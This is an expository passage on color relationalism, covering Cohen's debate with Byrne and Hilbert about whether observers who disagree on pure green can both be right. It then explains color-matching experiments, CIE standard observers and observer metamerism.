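Only two points in the argument are true by logic alone. The first is that either neither person is right, one is, or both are. The second is that at most one of them is right if colors are not relative to anything and pure green excludes bluish green. Cohen acknowledges that the rest of the argument is not deductive, so someone can accept all the facts about human vision and still reject the conclusion.

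Cohen also applies the argument to other species. Pigeons probably have four channels for color information where we have three, so two surfaces that match for us can look different to a pigeon. Declaring that only human vision counts would be arbitrary. Byrne and Hilbert allow that a human and a goldfish can both be right about the same object, and Cohen finds it awkward to deny this of two humans when the cases are so alike. His objection is a fair challenge to Byrne and Hilbert's assumption that two humans attribute colors from a single family.

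### What makes Brit right

To test step 2, Byrne and Hilbert describe two people, Brit and Mitt, who have both passed the standard tests. In ordinary light, the same chip looks pure green to Brit and yellowish green to Mitt. The argument needs the premise that Brit sees the chip correctly if and only if Mitt does. But if the chip is pure green, Brit sees it correctly and Mitt doesn't, so the premise is false. Byrne and Hilbert see nothing strange in this. People ordinarily call it an illusion when something looks a way that it isn't, and Brit and Mitt could also disagree about whether a picture hangs crookedly.

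Cohen objects, as he did in the exchange over true blue, that this explains what it means for Brit to be right, but not why Brit is right rather than Mitt. Byrne and Hilbert insist that they have answered the question. Their answer uses only the claims that chips have exact shades, that chips look to have exact shades, and that some shades exclude others. If any of these claims is wrong, they say, someone should argue against it.

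If the chip is pure green, that is enough to explain why Brit is right, just as a room temperature of 70 degrees is enough to explain why a thermometer that reads 70 is right. But if the chip is yellowish green, that explains equally well why Mitt is right. We still need to know which color the chip is, and what makes it that color. Byrne and Hilbert can say that the chip's reflectance belongs to the type that is pure green, but they concede that we can't identify that type using any existing theory. So Cohen is right that their answer restates the question.

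The question may still have an answer. Cohen goes too far when he says that every physical or psychological fact we could cite about one perceiver's response has a counterpart for the other's. If the chip is pure green, that fact favors Brit and has no counterpart favoring Mitt. We could exclude it only by assuming that there is no such fact, which is what the argument is supposed to support. We can fairly say only that nobody has identified a fact that favors either of them. The philosopher Mark Kalderon objects that a similar argument assumes the world contains nothing beyond the limits of human understanding. Cohen agrees that there could be color facts nobody can know, but thinks we have too little reason to believe in them.

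Byrne and Hilbert try to give a reason with an example of thermometers that can think. Some believe the temperature is 69 degrees, others 70 and others 71. They have no other way to check, but some of them are still right and the others wrong. Cohen replies by imagining the same thermometers at a party, where they disagree about whether a joke is funny. We feel no pressure to say that some of them are right about the joke and the others wrong. An analogy can therefore support either side, and we have to ask whether color is more like temperature or more like being funny.

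Cohen gives two reasons to think that color differs from temperature. First, we use temperature in many more causal generalizations than redness, which is a reason to believe in an underlying property that instruments can measure. Second, we let instruments overrule our senses about temperature, but if a scientist's detector classified an object as red when it persistently looked green to us, we would conclude that the detector was measuring something else. Cohen and Shaun Nichols also asked undergraduates about disagreements between members of different species. The students were more likely to think one side was right when the disagreement was about shape than when it was about color.

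The students' answers show how people think about color, which may differ from how color is. People also believed in a real temperature, and argued about which kind of thermometer measured it best, long before they had a theory of what it was. The lack of a theory of pure green is therefore not a strong objection to Byrne and Hilbert. But those earlier investigators could use one instrument to correct another, and we have no instrument that can correct Brit or Mitt. That gives us some reason to prefer an account on which neither needs correcting, provided it can explain what it is for a chip to be pure green *for Brit*.

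### What "look red" means in the definition

In Cohen's definition, S stands for a perceiver and C for circumstances such as the lighting and the background. Being red for S in C is the functional role of making things disposed to look red to S in C. A functional role is defined by what something does, not what it is made of, just as a can opener can be steel or gold as long as it opens cans. A banana and a glass of beer can therefore be the same yellow for you, although light bounces off the banana and passes through the beer. Byrne and Hilbert had to widen reflectance to productance to cover such cases. Things also keep their colors when nobody is looking at them, as they do on the dispositionalist view.

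Frank Jackson and Brian McLaughlin use the same roles but identify each color with whatever physical property fills the role. Pure green for Brit might then be one type of reflectance and pure green for Mitt another, and neither would be a relation. Cohen considers this the most promising alternative to relationalism, but objects that it makes some features of color accidental. Orange seems to be a mixed hue by its nature. A physical property that makes things look orange to us could make them appear to have a pure hue to creatures with different brains, so if orange were that property, it would be mixed only by accident. This is a version of Hardin's argument from structure, so it will be less convincing to anyone who thinks Byrne and Hilbert have answered Hardin.

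The main difficulty for Cohen's own definition is that the word "red" appears on both sides. Byrne and Hilbert illustrate the problem with a similar definition of poison, on which a plant is poisonous to Brandy, a human, if and only if it is disposed to look poisonous to Brandy. If nothing is poisonous as such, "look poisonous" doesn't mean anything definite until we say *poisonous to whom*. But if we add "to Brandy", the definition uses the phrase it was meant to explain. We understand what "poisonous to Brandy" means only because we have a better explanation, roughly that eating the plant makes Brandy sick.

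So what does "look red" mean in the definition of color?

- It could mean looking red as such. But relationalists deny that there is any such property as being red as such.
- It could mean looking red for S in C. Then the definition uses the phrase that it is supposed to explain.
- It could have its everyday sense. But Cohen holds that everyday color words stand for coarse-grained colors, which are also relations to perceivers, so they need the same explanation.

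Cohen says that something looks red to S in C if S's visual attention to it causes S, in a suitable way, to have an experience of red. He defines an experience of red as the type of mental state that people typically have when they attend to red things, so we still need to know what red things are. Byrne and Hilbert conclude that, without more reassurance, we have no reason to think that this describes any particular type of mental state, and that "red for S in C" may stand for nothing.

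Some critics also claim that the definition leads to an infinite regress. If being red is being disposed to look red, then to look red a thing must look disposed to look red, and to do that it must look disposed to look disposed to look red, and so on. Cohen has a good reply. A street can look wet without looking covered in H2O, even though being wet consists in being covered in H2O. So replacing a word after "looks" with its definition can make a true sentence false. This reply stops the regress, but it doesn't show that the definition explains anything.

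Cohen also points out that sighted people know what it is like for something to look red before they have any theory of color, so they can tell which experience the definition refers to. In the same way, people could recognize water before anyone knew its chemical composition. This explains how someone could understand the definition, but not what the experience consists in, or what Brit's experience of one chip has in common with Mitt's experience of another that makes both experiences of pure green.

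A complete reply would describe the experience without using color words. The experience might be a type of brain state, or a feeling that we can't analyze any further. Red for S would then be whatever produces that state or feeling in S, just as poison for S is whatever makes S sick. Cohen mentions both possibilities and deliberately doesn't choose between them. But nobody has found the brain state that goes with seeing pure green, and Byrne and Hilbert doubt that anyone can specify the feeling independently of the color, much as they doubted that Peacocke's red′ exists. Cohen also mentions the view that an experience is of red because it represents something as red. That view doesn't help, because it explains the experience in terms of the color.

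The experiments on unique hues suggest a more modest definition. We could define pure green for an observer as the light that the observer calls "too blue" as often as "too yellow", as in Schmidt's experiment. This definition would be as clear as that of poison, and we wouldn't have to call any light green ourselves. But it defines pure green by what people say, which may depend partly on how much blue they tolerate in a green they call pure.

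The charge of circularity shows that the relationalist definition is incomplete without an account of color experience that doesn't depend on color, not that relationalism is false. The modern dispositionalist formula also uses "red" twice, but there the word can at least stand for the same property both times.

### Many colors at once, or one color relative to a perceiver

Even if Brit and Mitt are both right, colors may not be relations. According to color pluralism, which Vivian Mizrahi and Mark Kalderon defend, the chip is both pure green all over and yellowish green all over, whether or not anyone looks at it. Brit's eyes and circumstances determine only which of these colors Brit can see. In a passage that Cohen quotes, Kalderon accuses relationalists of confusing the color someone perceives with the conditions for perceiving it.

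Pluralists have to give up the belief that nothing can be pure green and yellowish green all over at once. Cohen suggests they could trace this belief to a limit of human vision, since no normal visual system presents something as having both colors at the same time. They also need to avoid saying that the chip both has and lacks yellowishness, which they can do by treating yellowishness as a feature of colors that one of the chip's colors has and another lacks.

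Cohen's main objection to pluralism uses an example from the philosopher Adam Pautz. Maxwell and Twin Maxwell have exactly the same kinds and numbers of cones, but their visual systems process the signals differently, so the same surface looks like a mixed hue to Maxwell and a pure hue to Twin Maxwell. Pluralists want to say that the surface has both colors and that each perceiver sees one of them. But the two perceivers' cones respond to the surface in exactly the same way, so it is hard to see how they could detect different properties of it. Relationalists avoid this problem, because the surface is disposed to look one way to Maxwell and another way to Twin Maxwell.

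Kalderon replies that nobody has described the case fully enough to show it is possible. That seems too cautious, because measured differences between people's eyes explain so little of the variation in unique hues that later processing probably explains some of it. A better reply is to question the theory of representation behind the objection. On most current theories, roughly, a visual state represents whatever property its function is to detect, which is why Maxwell and Twin Maxwell seem to represent the same property. Cohen thinks these theories are not fully adequate, partly because of cases like this one. A pluralist can agree, but then needs a theory on which the two represent different colors of the surface, and Cohen argues that nobody has supplied one.

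Andy Egan and Berit Brogaard have developed another alternative, color relativism, which Brogaard defends but Egan does not commit to. According to Byrne and Hilbert, relationalism implies that there are as many pure greens as there are combinations of perceiver and circumstances. A relativist believes in only one pure green, which the chip has relative to Brit and lacks relative to Mitt. Time zones offer a comparison. When someone in London says that it is noon, we could treat the statement as the relationalist treats color, and take it as short for "it is noon in London", which is true everywhere. Or we could treat it as the relativist treats color, and take it as complete, but true relative to London and false relative to Tokyo.

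An advantage of relativism is that Brit and Mitt are talking about the same property when one calls the chip pure green and the other denies it. But it implies that "the chip is pure green" is never simply true or false, which requires a theory of truth that Byrne and Hilbert regard as highly controversial. Relativism also faces the charge of circularity, since Egan, too, explains what it is to be red relative to a perceiver partly in terms of looking red.

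Byrne and Hilbert also doubt that relativism implies that both people are right. Relative to Brit, the chip is pure green and Brit sees it correctly. Relative to Mitt, it is yellowish green and Brit is mistaken. To conclude that both are right, a relativist has to show that we should judge each person's perception relative to that person. Relationalists don't need this step, because they treat the color itself as a relation to the perceiver.

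## Error and disagreement if colors are relations

If the chip is pure green for Brit and yellowish green for Mitt, both of them see it correctly. The same reasoning seems to apply to every other color appearance. A white wall that looks pink at sunset is pink for that viewer in that light, and a navy sweater that looks black in a dim closet is black for its owner there. If every appearance reveals some relational color, nobody ever sees a color wrongly.

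In *A Relationalist's Guide to Error About Color Perception*, Cohen says he would give up relationalism if he could not answer this worry. People often correct their own and each other's color judgments, and the simplest explanation is that they sometimes see colors wrongly. Many philosophers also hold that a mental state can represent the world only if it could misrepresent it. Relationalists can't easily reject this view, because their own argument treats color experiences as representations that can be accurate or inaccurate.

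Relationalism may also rule out disagreement, since the chip can be both pure green for Brit and yellowish green for Mitt. Byrne and Hilbert point out that agreement has the same problem. Brit and Mitt would both say that the chip is green, but if Brit means green for Brit and Mitt means green for Mitt, they have not agreed about anything.

### The colors we see and the colors we talk about

Cohen addresses this problem by distinguishing two kinds of relational color. Fine-grained colors are relative to one exact state of a visual system and one exact scene. The state includes the person's cone sensitivities, the density of their macular pigment and whatever their eyes have just adapted to. The scene includes the lighting, the background and the viewing angle. Roughly, a factor is included if changing it alone can change how things look. According to Cohen, fine-grained colors are the ones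 that vision represents.

Coarse-grained colors are relative to the broad kinds of perceiver and circumstance that a conversation concerns, and Cohen thinks these are the colors we talk and think about. On his account, a sentence such as "the lemon is yellow", said in a context K, is true if and only if the lemon is yellow for the perceivers relevant in K, in the circumstances relevant in K. Usually those are people much like the speaker, in the kinds of light they normally encounter. Speakers don't have to mention any of this, just as a driver who claims to be doing 60 miles per hour doesn't have to add "relative to the road". When other perceivers or conditions matter, we say so, as when we remark that a tomato is red for us but not for a bee.

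This makes disagreement possible again. If one person says that a folder is red and another, in the same conversation, says that it isn't, the second person is denying that the folder has the property the first said it has.

It is often vague which perceivers are relevant. People with normal vision are relevant and mantis shrimp, which have at least ten types of light receptor, are not, but people with a mild color vision deficiency are a borderline case. Cohen expects color words to be vague in the same way. He also denies that the relevant perceivers see a thing's true color. Similarly, having fewer than 100 hairs may count as being bald in some conversations, but nobody would conclude that there is a natural division between people at 100 hairs.

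The philosopher Keith Allen doubts that color words work like this. Suppose a bucket and a spade match, but both look blue to Jack and blue-green to Jill. It would be strange to say "the bucket is blue, but the spade is blue-green", though we can easily call something a small elephant but not a small animal. Cohen, in *Redness, Reality, and Relationalism*, replies that it is also hard to change the standard for words such as "nearby" and "enemy" mid-sentence, although they clearly depend on context. But he concedes that his rule may not describe what people now mean. He offers it as a revision, like the one we might make to how we talk about motion after learning that speed is relative to a frame of reference. Cohen accepts that if his rule is a revision, the way people use color words is no evidence for relationalism.

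### Three kinds of error

Someone who drunkenly hallucinates a pink elephant makes the first kind of error Cohen describes. The experience is not accurate, because nothing in the room is both an elephant and pink for anyone. But as Cohen admits, the experience is wrong mainly because there is no elephant, and a relationalist about color has to allow for errors about the colors of things that exist.

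His second example is a ripe tomato with telekinetic powers. It would ordinarily look red, but it bypasses the eye, acts on the brain's visual areas and makes the viewer see green. Cohen could say that the tomato is green for that viewer in those circumstances. He prefers to call the experience an error, because an experience counts as visual only if it comes about in roughly the way that vision normally works. He has no exact test for which causes are too deviant, but such cases are very rare.

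The third kind of error is common. Cohen once parked a red rental car in daylight and came back for it at night, when the parking lot's sodium lamps made it look gray, and he walked past it several times. On his account, the car really was gray for him in that light, so he saw its fine-grained color correctly. But because he didn't realize that the light was unusual, he wrongly concluded that the car was gray in the everyday sense, which means gray for people like him in the light they usually encounter. People can make the same kind of mistake when their own vision, rather than the light, is unusual. An example is someone who assumes that their eyes are working as usual after an experimenter has slipped a drug into their coffee that changes how tomatoes look.

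This covers most of what people ordinarily call color illusions, but it puts the mistake in the step from seeing to thinking. Many people would say instead that the car *looked* a color that it wasn't. Cohen answers that we can be confident that such errors occur even if we can't tell, just by reflecting, which part of the mind makes them.

In *Redder and Realer*, Cohen does offer one example of an error in vision itself. In a well-known picture by Edward Adelson, a shadow falls across a checkerboard, and two squares printed in the same gray look very different. Cohen says the visual system wrongly represents them as squares that would still look different if we saw both in the same conditions. This error requires no beliefs about what is normal, but it concerns whether two colors match, not which color either square has.

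Byrne and Hilbert also raise a problem about animals. A macaque can learn that pressing a yellow button brings food, so it seems to know something about yellow. On Cohen's account, that yellow is yellow for normal perceivers in normal circumstances, and a monkey is unlikely to have normal perceivers in mind. Cohen answered a similar objection in an earlier article by saying that animals and infants can make such assumptions tacitly, as infants seem to assume that objects move along continuous paths. This is plausible for the assumption that the light is ordinary, because an animal could act on it and make a mistake under a strange lamp. It is harder to think of what a monkey could do to reveal an assumption about other perceivers.

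### Roberts's objection

Roberts, in *Color relationalism, ordinary illusion, and color incompatibility*, argues that Cohen's treatment of error conflicts with Cohen's argument for relationalism. That argument depends on the premise that when two perceptions of a color conflict, nothing makes one of them right rather than the other. But the car in the parking lot is red in the coarse-grained sense, so Cohen was right about it by day and wrong at night. The case is not exceptional, because people nearly always assume that they are normal perceivers in normal circumstances. By Cohen's account, they therefore nearly always attribute coarse-grained colors, which they can get right or wrong.

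If people see coarse-grained colors as well as think about them, the premise is false. Cohen sometimes writes as though they do, as when he calls the third kind of error a textbook case of perceptual illusion. More often he confines coarse-grained colors to thought and speech. Roberts thinks this restriction only softens the conflict. A thought about a color is right if the thing has the property the thought attributes to it, and the same could be true of a perception. So anyone who can imagine what makes one thought right rather than another should be able to imagine the same for perceptions. Byrne and Hilbert have always said that perceptions of color work this way.

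Cohen can reply to this second version of the objection that the car counts as red and not gray only because the people talking about it care about daylight. A guard who only ever works under the lamps might sensibly call it gray. Cohen can say that nothing except such a choice of lighting makes one perception right, which is all that the argument from variation needs. But he often supports his premise by saying that it is hard to imagine what could favor one perception over another, and Roberts has shown that this is not so hard. Cohen needs a separate reason to think that seeing, unlike thinking, has no standard that some competent people fail to meet.

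Roberts also sees a double standard in Cohen's argument. Cohen rejects the idea that only human vision reveals colors, partly because it would mean revising much of what ordinary people and scientists say. But positing fine-grained and coarse-grained ways of being red is also a revision, since the kinds of red that people normally recognize are shades such as scarlet.

### Whether anyone sees fine-grained colors

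Byrne and Hilbert accept that things may have extremely specific colors, but doubt that anyone sees colors as specific as Cohen's. They imagine a bowl of bananas and oranges. On Cohen's view, if you swap one banana for an orange, the scene is different, so you see a different fine-grained color in every other piece of fruit. If you look at a white wall for a few seconds and then back at the bowl, your eyes have adapted, and all the colors are new again. If the light brightens slightly and your cones adapt slightly, the two changes can cancel out, so that the fruit looks just as it did but has a different fine-grained color for you. Two things that look the same at different times will almost never have the same fine-grained color.

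This makes it puzzling how people can match colors at all. Cohen replies that when two things seem to match, vision represents that they would have the same fine-grained color if both were in the circumstances one of them is in now. This reply fits the results of matching experiments, but it turns "these look the same" into a claim about what would happen in other conditions.

Byrne and Hilbert also argue that the visual system could not work out which fine-grained color a thing has, because it would have to recover the values of dozens of factors that interact in complicated ways. Cohen answers that he counts a factor only if there is evidence that visual systems are sensitive to it, and that there is therefore no reason to think they cannot recover these factors. This seems to confuse being affected by a factor with detecting it. If the spring in a kitchen scale softens in hot weather,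 the temperature affects the reading, but nobody can tell the temperature from the dial. Similarly, Brit's macular pigment could affect how the chip looks to Brit although nothing in Brit's visual system measures the pigment.

Perhaps vision does not need to measure these factors. Allen objected that it would be pointless for an experience to specify whose visual system is involved, because each of us always uses the same one. Cohen agrees that the perceiver has no use for this information, but says it helps the theorist, who has to explain variation without calling nearly everyone mistaken. But then it is less clear in what sense Brit *sees* the color the theorist describes.

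Even if the visual system could recover all the factors, it would still make mistakes, as any mechanism does. It might overestimate the brightness of the light and represent the chip as pure green for Brit in that brighter light. If the chip would not look pure green to Brit in light that bright, Brit misperceives it. Byrne and Hilbert conclude that even relationalism can't guarantee that Brit is right. A relationalist looking for errors in vision itself might welcome this one, but would then have to stop saying that variation between normal people never involves a mistake.

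Their last objection is that fine-grained colors are useless. A gardener may learn that the tastiest tomatoes of some variety are slightly yellowish green with well-developed stripes. The fine-grained colors of those tomatoes differ at every viewing, so there would be nothing to learn about them. Cohen agrees that fine-grained colors may have no practical importance. He thinks the gardener relies on coarse-grained colors, and that it is enough that people can respond to those. That answers the objection, but it leaves fine-grained colors with little purpose except to make conflicting perceptions veridical. The case for them then rests almost entirely on the argument from variation, which Cohen says is no stronger or weaker than before.

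### Whether Brit and Mitt are both right

Coarse-grained colors recur, guide behavior and allow for error, but Byrne and Hilbert argue that they allow for too much error. When Brit says in an ordinary conversation that the chip is pure green, under Cohen's rule this means that it is pure green for normal perceivers in normal circumstances. But nothing is pure green for normal perceivers in general, which was also the problem with the dispositionalist formula, so what Brit says is false. When Mitt calls the chip yellowish green, that is false for the same reason. Relationalism was supposed to make both of them right, but they are right only about their fine-grained colors, which neither of them was thinking or talking about.

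If Mitt also denies that the chip is pure green, the denial is true and contradicts what Brit said. But the same denial would be true of every chip in the set, so Mitt gets little credit for being right about this one.

Cohen's best defense is that a context can narrow the group of relevant perceivers. If Brit is alone and choosing paint for Brit's own kitchen, "pure green" could mean pure green for Brit. Byrne and Hilbert doubt that this would happen in an ordinary conversation, and the defense is even harder to apply when two people with normal vision are talking to each other. In a note in *Redder and Realer*, Cohen says it isn't obvious how to interpret what two such people say. He says several interpretations are worth taking seriously, and that the two people disagree under some of them but not under others.

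If the relevant group narrows to Brit when Brit speaks and to Mitt when Mitt speaks, both say something true but they do not disagree. If it narrows to Brit throughout, they disagree and Mitt is wrong, but we then need to explain why the conversation should favor Brit. If it stays broad, neither names the chip's color correctly. None of these options allows for faultless disagreement, in which two people really disagree and neither is mistaken. Part of relationalism's appeal was that it seemed to allow for such disagreement.

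The problem mostly concerns exact shades. Almost everyone with normal vision sees a fire engine as red, so "the fire engine is red" is true by Cohen's rule, and someone who says otherwise is wrong.

### Whether colors look relational

Another objection is that colors do not look like relations. McGinn, who had defended the relativity of color in 1983, makes this objection in a passage that Cohen quotes. He argues that we see red as a simple property of an object's surface, much as we see its shape. Being red does not look like being to the left of something. He concludes that if colors were relations to perceivers, everyone would be under an illusion about them all the time.

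Cohen's critics allow that the colors on the back of a compact disc look relational, because they shift whenever we tilt the disc. Cohen replies that the colors of ordinary matte objects also shift with the viewer and the conditions, but that it takes more effort to notice. He concludes that a single glance can't reveal whether a color is relational. We have to compare several looks and reason about the differences, and he thinks the evidence then favors relationalism.

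The first half of this reply is convincing, since a property can fail to look relational without looking non-relational. The second half is weaker, because variation in how something looks doesn't always mean that it has several properties. The philosopher Joshua Gert describes a pink shirt that looks brighter near a lamp and darker in a fold. He holds that the shirt has one color throughout, which can look different just as one shape looks different from different angles. To rule out Gert's view, Cohen has to go back to his other arguments.

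Philosophers on both sides have also surveyed people without philosophical training. *Colour relationalism and the real deliverances of introspection* (Roberts, Andow and Schmidtke, 2014) describes a 2010 study by Cohen and Nichols of undergraduates in an introductory logic class. The students read about aliens who had learned fluent English from books but whose perceptual systems differed from ours. In one story, a human and an alien look at a ripe tomato in good light from a meter away, and the human calls it red while the alien calls it green. In another, the human calls a compact disc round and the alien calls it triangular. The students could say that the human was right, that the alien was right, or that there was no fact of the matter because different people have different visual experiences. The last answer was chosen by 47% of students for the tomato and 30.9% for the disc.

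The figure for shape made Roberts and colleagues suspicious, because hardly anyone thinks a disc is round only relative to a perceiver. They found several features of the study that could have inflated both numbers. The last answer combined different claims, including one that anyone can accept, that people's visual experiences differ. Students who were sure there was a fact about the tomato had to say who was right, even if they didn't know. Some may have thought that aliens with different senses would mean something else by "red", and others may have chosen the last answer to avoid blaming anyone.

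In their own experiment, 129 people took an online survey, 31 of whom had postgraduate experience in philosophy. Instead of aliens, the story concerned two fluent English speakers with normal eyesight, Alex and Harry, who look at an object from the same position in typical light. Sixty-five participants read that Harry calls the object red and Alex calls it green. The rest read that Harry calls it round and Alex calls it cube shaped. Participants rated seven statements on a ten-point scale. The most important one was that there is an absolute fact about the object's color (or shape), regardless of how it appears to Alex and Harry and of what they think, say or do. Most participants seemed to reject relationalism, and most found it no less intuitive that colors are objective than that shapes are. Their intuitions about color and shape differed only when the question was about what people say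 about an object and not about the object itself.

This is better evidence than the earlier study, but it is weaker evidence against Cohen than it may seem. On his account, whether an object is red for normal perceivers does not depend on how it looks to Alex or Harry in particular, so a relationalist could agree with most of the key statement and object only to the word "absolute". The questions in both studies were also about red and green, which people with normal vision hardly ever confuse. Neither study included a case in which two people choose different chips as pure green, which is the relationalists' strongest case.

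### How finely to relativize

The trouble with Brit and Mitt does not depend on the details of Cohen's theory. Suppose some factor affects how things look to competent perceivers. If we leave it out when we say what a color is relative to, two people who differ only in that factor can see the same chip differently although a single standard applies to both, and at most one of them meets it. If we include it, each is judged by a separate standard and both can be right, but we can no longer use the difference between them to show that either made a mistake. Once we include everything that affects a response, almost no mistakes are left except hallucinations and telekinetic tomatoes.

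An intermediate option is to make colors relative to one person in ordinary daylight. Brit could then be wrong about a car's color under sodium lamps, but would not be wrong merely for differing from Mitt. But even one person's choices of pure green vary from session to session. If pure green for Brit is Brit's average choice, then on some days Brit looks carefully in good light and still gets it wrong. If we also make the color relative to the day, Brit is no longer wrong on those days, but there is also no sense in which Brit could have done better by looking again.

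The same choice arises for any property that depends on a response, including how good an answer is if that depends on the rater. Making the standard relative to everything that affects the response makes error almost impossible, while under a broader one some competent judges are wrong. Our purpose can help us decide how broad to make the standard. Someone looking for a parked car needs to know what color it is for most people in daylight, but someone painting their own bedroom may only need to know how the paint will look to them in that room. If they share the bedroom with someone who sees a different shade as pure green, they have to decide again whose color vision to use as the standard.

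## How color measurement sets standards for many observers

A paint company can't ask every customer which green looks pure, and a film studio can't prepare a separate version of a film for each viewer, so both need a specification that a factory or a projector can meet. They avoid the disagreement between Brit and Mitt by asking which lights match rather than which one looks pure green. People also differ in which lights they see as matching, but scientists can allow for much of that difference.

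### Matching one light with three others

In a color-matching experiment, the observer looks at a disk split down the middle. A test light of nearly one wavelength fills one half, and the observer mixes three reference lights in the other half until the two halves look the same. *Apparatus and method for measuring individual color-matching functions* (Ragoo, Farup and Wold, 2024) describes a recent version. The observer sat in a dark room about 80 centimeters from a disk 2 centimeters across and turned three knobs, which controlled red, green and blue lamps. The 33 test lights ranged from 400 to 720 nanometers in steps of 10.

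Some test lights are too vivid for any mixture to match. A blue-green light of 490 nanometers, for example, looks more saturated than any mixture of the green and blue lamps. The observer adds red to the test light, which makes it paler, until the two halves match. The experimenter records this as a negative amount of red, because adding red to one side has the same effect on the match as taking it away from the other.

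When the observer has matched every test light, the experimenter plots the amount of each reference light against wavelength. The three resulting curves are that observer's color-matching functions. Ragoo and colleagues measured these functions for only three observers, who each spent 15 to 20 hours on the task and made about three matches for most test lights. At some wavelengths, the three observers' 95% confidence intervals did not overlap, which suggests real differences between the observers and not just inconsistent matching.

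### From a light to three numbers

Researchers don't have to repeat this experiment for every lamp and paint, because color matches are additive. If one light matches one mixture and a second light matches another, the two lights together match the two mixtures together. This rule is only approximately true. It holds well for small, bright disks but can fail in dim light, when the rods, the cells that serve night vision, also respond.

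Any light is a sum of lights of single wavelengths, so we can use the color-matching functions to calculate what will match it. If P(λ) is the light's power at wavelength λ, we calculate three sums over all wavelengths:

- X = Σ P(λ) · x̄(λ)
- Y = Σ P(λ) · ȳ(λ)
- Z = Σ P(λ) · z̄(λ)

The functions x̄, ȳ and z̄ are lists of weights in a published table. In the 1931 table, which Munsell Colour Science for Painters reproduces, one unit of light at 435 nanometers adds 0.3285 to X, 0.0168 to Y and 1.6230 to Z. For a paint chip, P(λ) is the lamp's power at each wavelength multiplied by the chip's reflectance there. Two lights with the same X, Y and Z match for the observer the table describes, even if they have no wavelength in common. A customer can therefore order paint by specifying X, Y and Z, a lamp and a tolerance.

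### A match for one observer but not another

Suppose one light contains only the wavelength 580 nanometers, and another mixes 540 and 620 nanometers. The weights below are made-up round numbers to simplify the arithmetic, and the Z weights at these wavelengths are all zero.

| Wavelength | Standard observer: X, Y | Second observer: X, Y |
|---|---|---|
| 540 nm | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| 580 nm | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
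| 620 nm | 3, 1 | 2, 1 |

For the standard observer, one unit of the 580-nanometer light gives X = 4 and Y = 4. A mixture of one unit each of the 540 and 620 lights gives X = 1 + 3 = 4 and Y = 3 + 1 = 4, so it matches the 580 light. The second observer responds less to the 620 light, which adds 2 to X instead of 3. The 580 light still gives 4 and 4, but the mixture gives X = 1 + 2 = 3 and Y = 4, so it looks too green.

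The second observer can restore the match with 0.8 units of 540 and 1.6 units of 620, which gives 4 and 4 again. But for the standard observer this mixture gives X = 0.8 + 4.8 = 5.6 and Y = 2.4 + 1.6 = 4, so it looks too red. No mixture of these two wavelengths matches the 580 light for both observers.

Color scientists use the term observer metamerism for cases like this, where two lights match for one observer but not for another. It is worst for lights made of a few narrow bands of wavelengths. Korchagin, Lobarev and colleagues (2026) explain in *An acousto-optic colorimeter for color psychophysics* that a narrow band tests an observer's color-matching functions at essentially one wavelength, while a broad band averages over many. If the red part of the mixture had covered a wide range of wavelengths, the second observer's weak response at 620 nanometers would have mattered less.

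This has become a practical problem because manufacturers use narrower bands to produce more vivid colors. Korchagin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which people matched whites on an ordinary LCD screen and a laser projector by eye. By the standard calculation, these matching whites were up to 18.5 units apart, on a scale where a difference of about one unit is barely visible. In *Evaluating color consistency between the LCD display and varied*, 30 observers made 9,300 matches across displays. Their matches differed most from one another with a laser projector, less with a Mini-LED display and least with conventional LCDs. *Mapping Quantitative Observer Metamerism of Displays* identifies whitish highlights as a likely source of disagreement in cinemas with laser projectors.

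### Standards for an average observer

The standard observer that most of the imaging industry uses dates from 1931. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE), which sets standards for light and color, derived it from color-matching experiments that John Guild and W. D. Wright ran in the 1920s. Long and Fairchild (2014), in *Modeling Observer Variability and Metamerism Failure in Electronic Color Displays*, count 17 observers in total. The observers looked at a disk two degrees across, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length.

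The CIE converted the average amounts of red, green and blue light to X, Y and Z before publishing them, so that none of the weights would be negative, which suited the measuring instruments of the time. It also made the Y weights equal to a 1924 table of the eye's sensitivity to brightness at each wavelength. That table underestimates sensitivity to short wavelengths, so the 1931 observer is inaccurate for blues and violets. Deane Judd and later Johannes Vos proposed corrections, but the CIE never made them a standard.

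In 1964 the CIE added a second standard observer for larger areas of color. It is based on better evidence than the first, from 49 people in one study and 27 in another, who all matched disks ten degrees across. The current standard, ISO/CIE (2019), uses the first observer for areas of about one to four degrees and the second for larger ones. Despite the better evidence for the second, most imaging companies have stayed with the first. Long and Fairchild point out that the 1964 observer has no mathematical connection to the brightness measurements that industry uses everywhere else.

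An average doesn't show how far people differ from it. In 1989 the CIE tried to provide this information with the Standard Deviate Observer, a set of typical deviations calculated from differences among the 49 observers. A manufacturer could use it to estimate the range of mismatches that people would see in two colors that match for the standard observer. But several studies found that it greatly underestimated how much real people differ, so a manufacturer who relied on it would have underestimated the range of mismatches.

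The CIE's 2006 model starts from the parts of the eye. It treats the lens and the macular pigment as filters in front of the cones, so that

cone sensitivity = absorption by the cone pigment × 10^(−macular density − lens density)

at each wavelength. A total density of 0.3 lets through about half the light, and a density of 0.6 about a quarter. The user enters an age and the size of the colored area. Age matters because the lens becomes denser, by 38% between the ages of 20 and 60 according to an estimate that Ragoo and colleagues cite. If a 20-year-old's lens had a density of 0.5 at some short wavelength, the corresponding density at 60 would be 0.69, and the lens would let through about 20% of the light instead of 32%. Size matters because a larger area extends beyond the densest part of the macular pigment.

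The 2006 model gives the same functions to everyone of the same age viewing an area of the same size. But age accounts for only about half of the variation in lens density, and the model leaves out individual differences in the macular pigment and the cones.

### Standards for one person

*Individual Colorimetric Observer Model* (Asano, Fairchild and Blondé, 2016) adds eight numbers to the 2006 model to describe how a person differs from the average for their age. Two are deviations in the density of the lens and the macular pigment. Three are deviations in the density of the pigments in the L, M and S cones, and three are shifts in the wavelengths at which those pigments absorb best. If all eight numbers are zero, the model is identical to the 2006 model.

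The researchers then needed to know how much each of the eight numbers varies in the population. They first collected estimates from earlier studies, but a model with those estimates predicted too much variation in people's matches. They suggested that the published figures also included measurement error and inconsistency within individual observers. To correct for this, they used matches from Asano's doctoral research, in which 151 people with normal color vision had each made five matches three times. They fitted the model to the matches of 75 people and kept the other 76 for testing. The fit barely changed the estimated variation in the lens and macular pigment, but it halved the estimates for the cone pigments.

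To predict how much a population will disagree, the model draws the eight numbers at random thousands of times and calculates the matches each imaginary observer would make. In tests on three sets of data, the predicted spread ranged from 5% too small to 22% too large, which is close enough for a display maker who needs a rough estimate of how much an audience will disagree. But among the 76 new observers, the predicted and measured variances differed significantly on nine of ten measures. Asano and colleagues judged the remaining difference small in practice because it was about as large as the inconsistency in one person's own matches.

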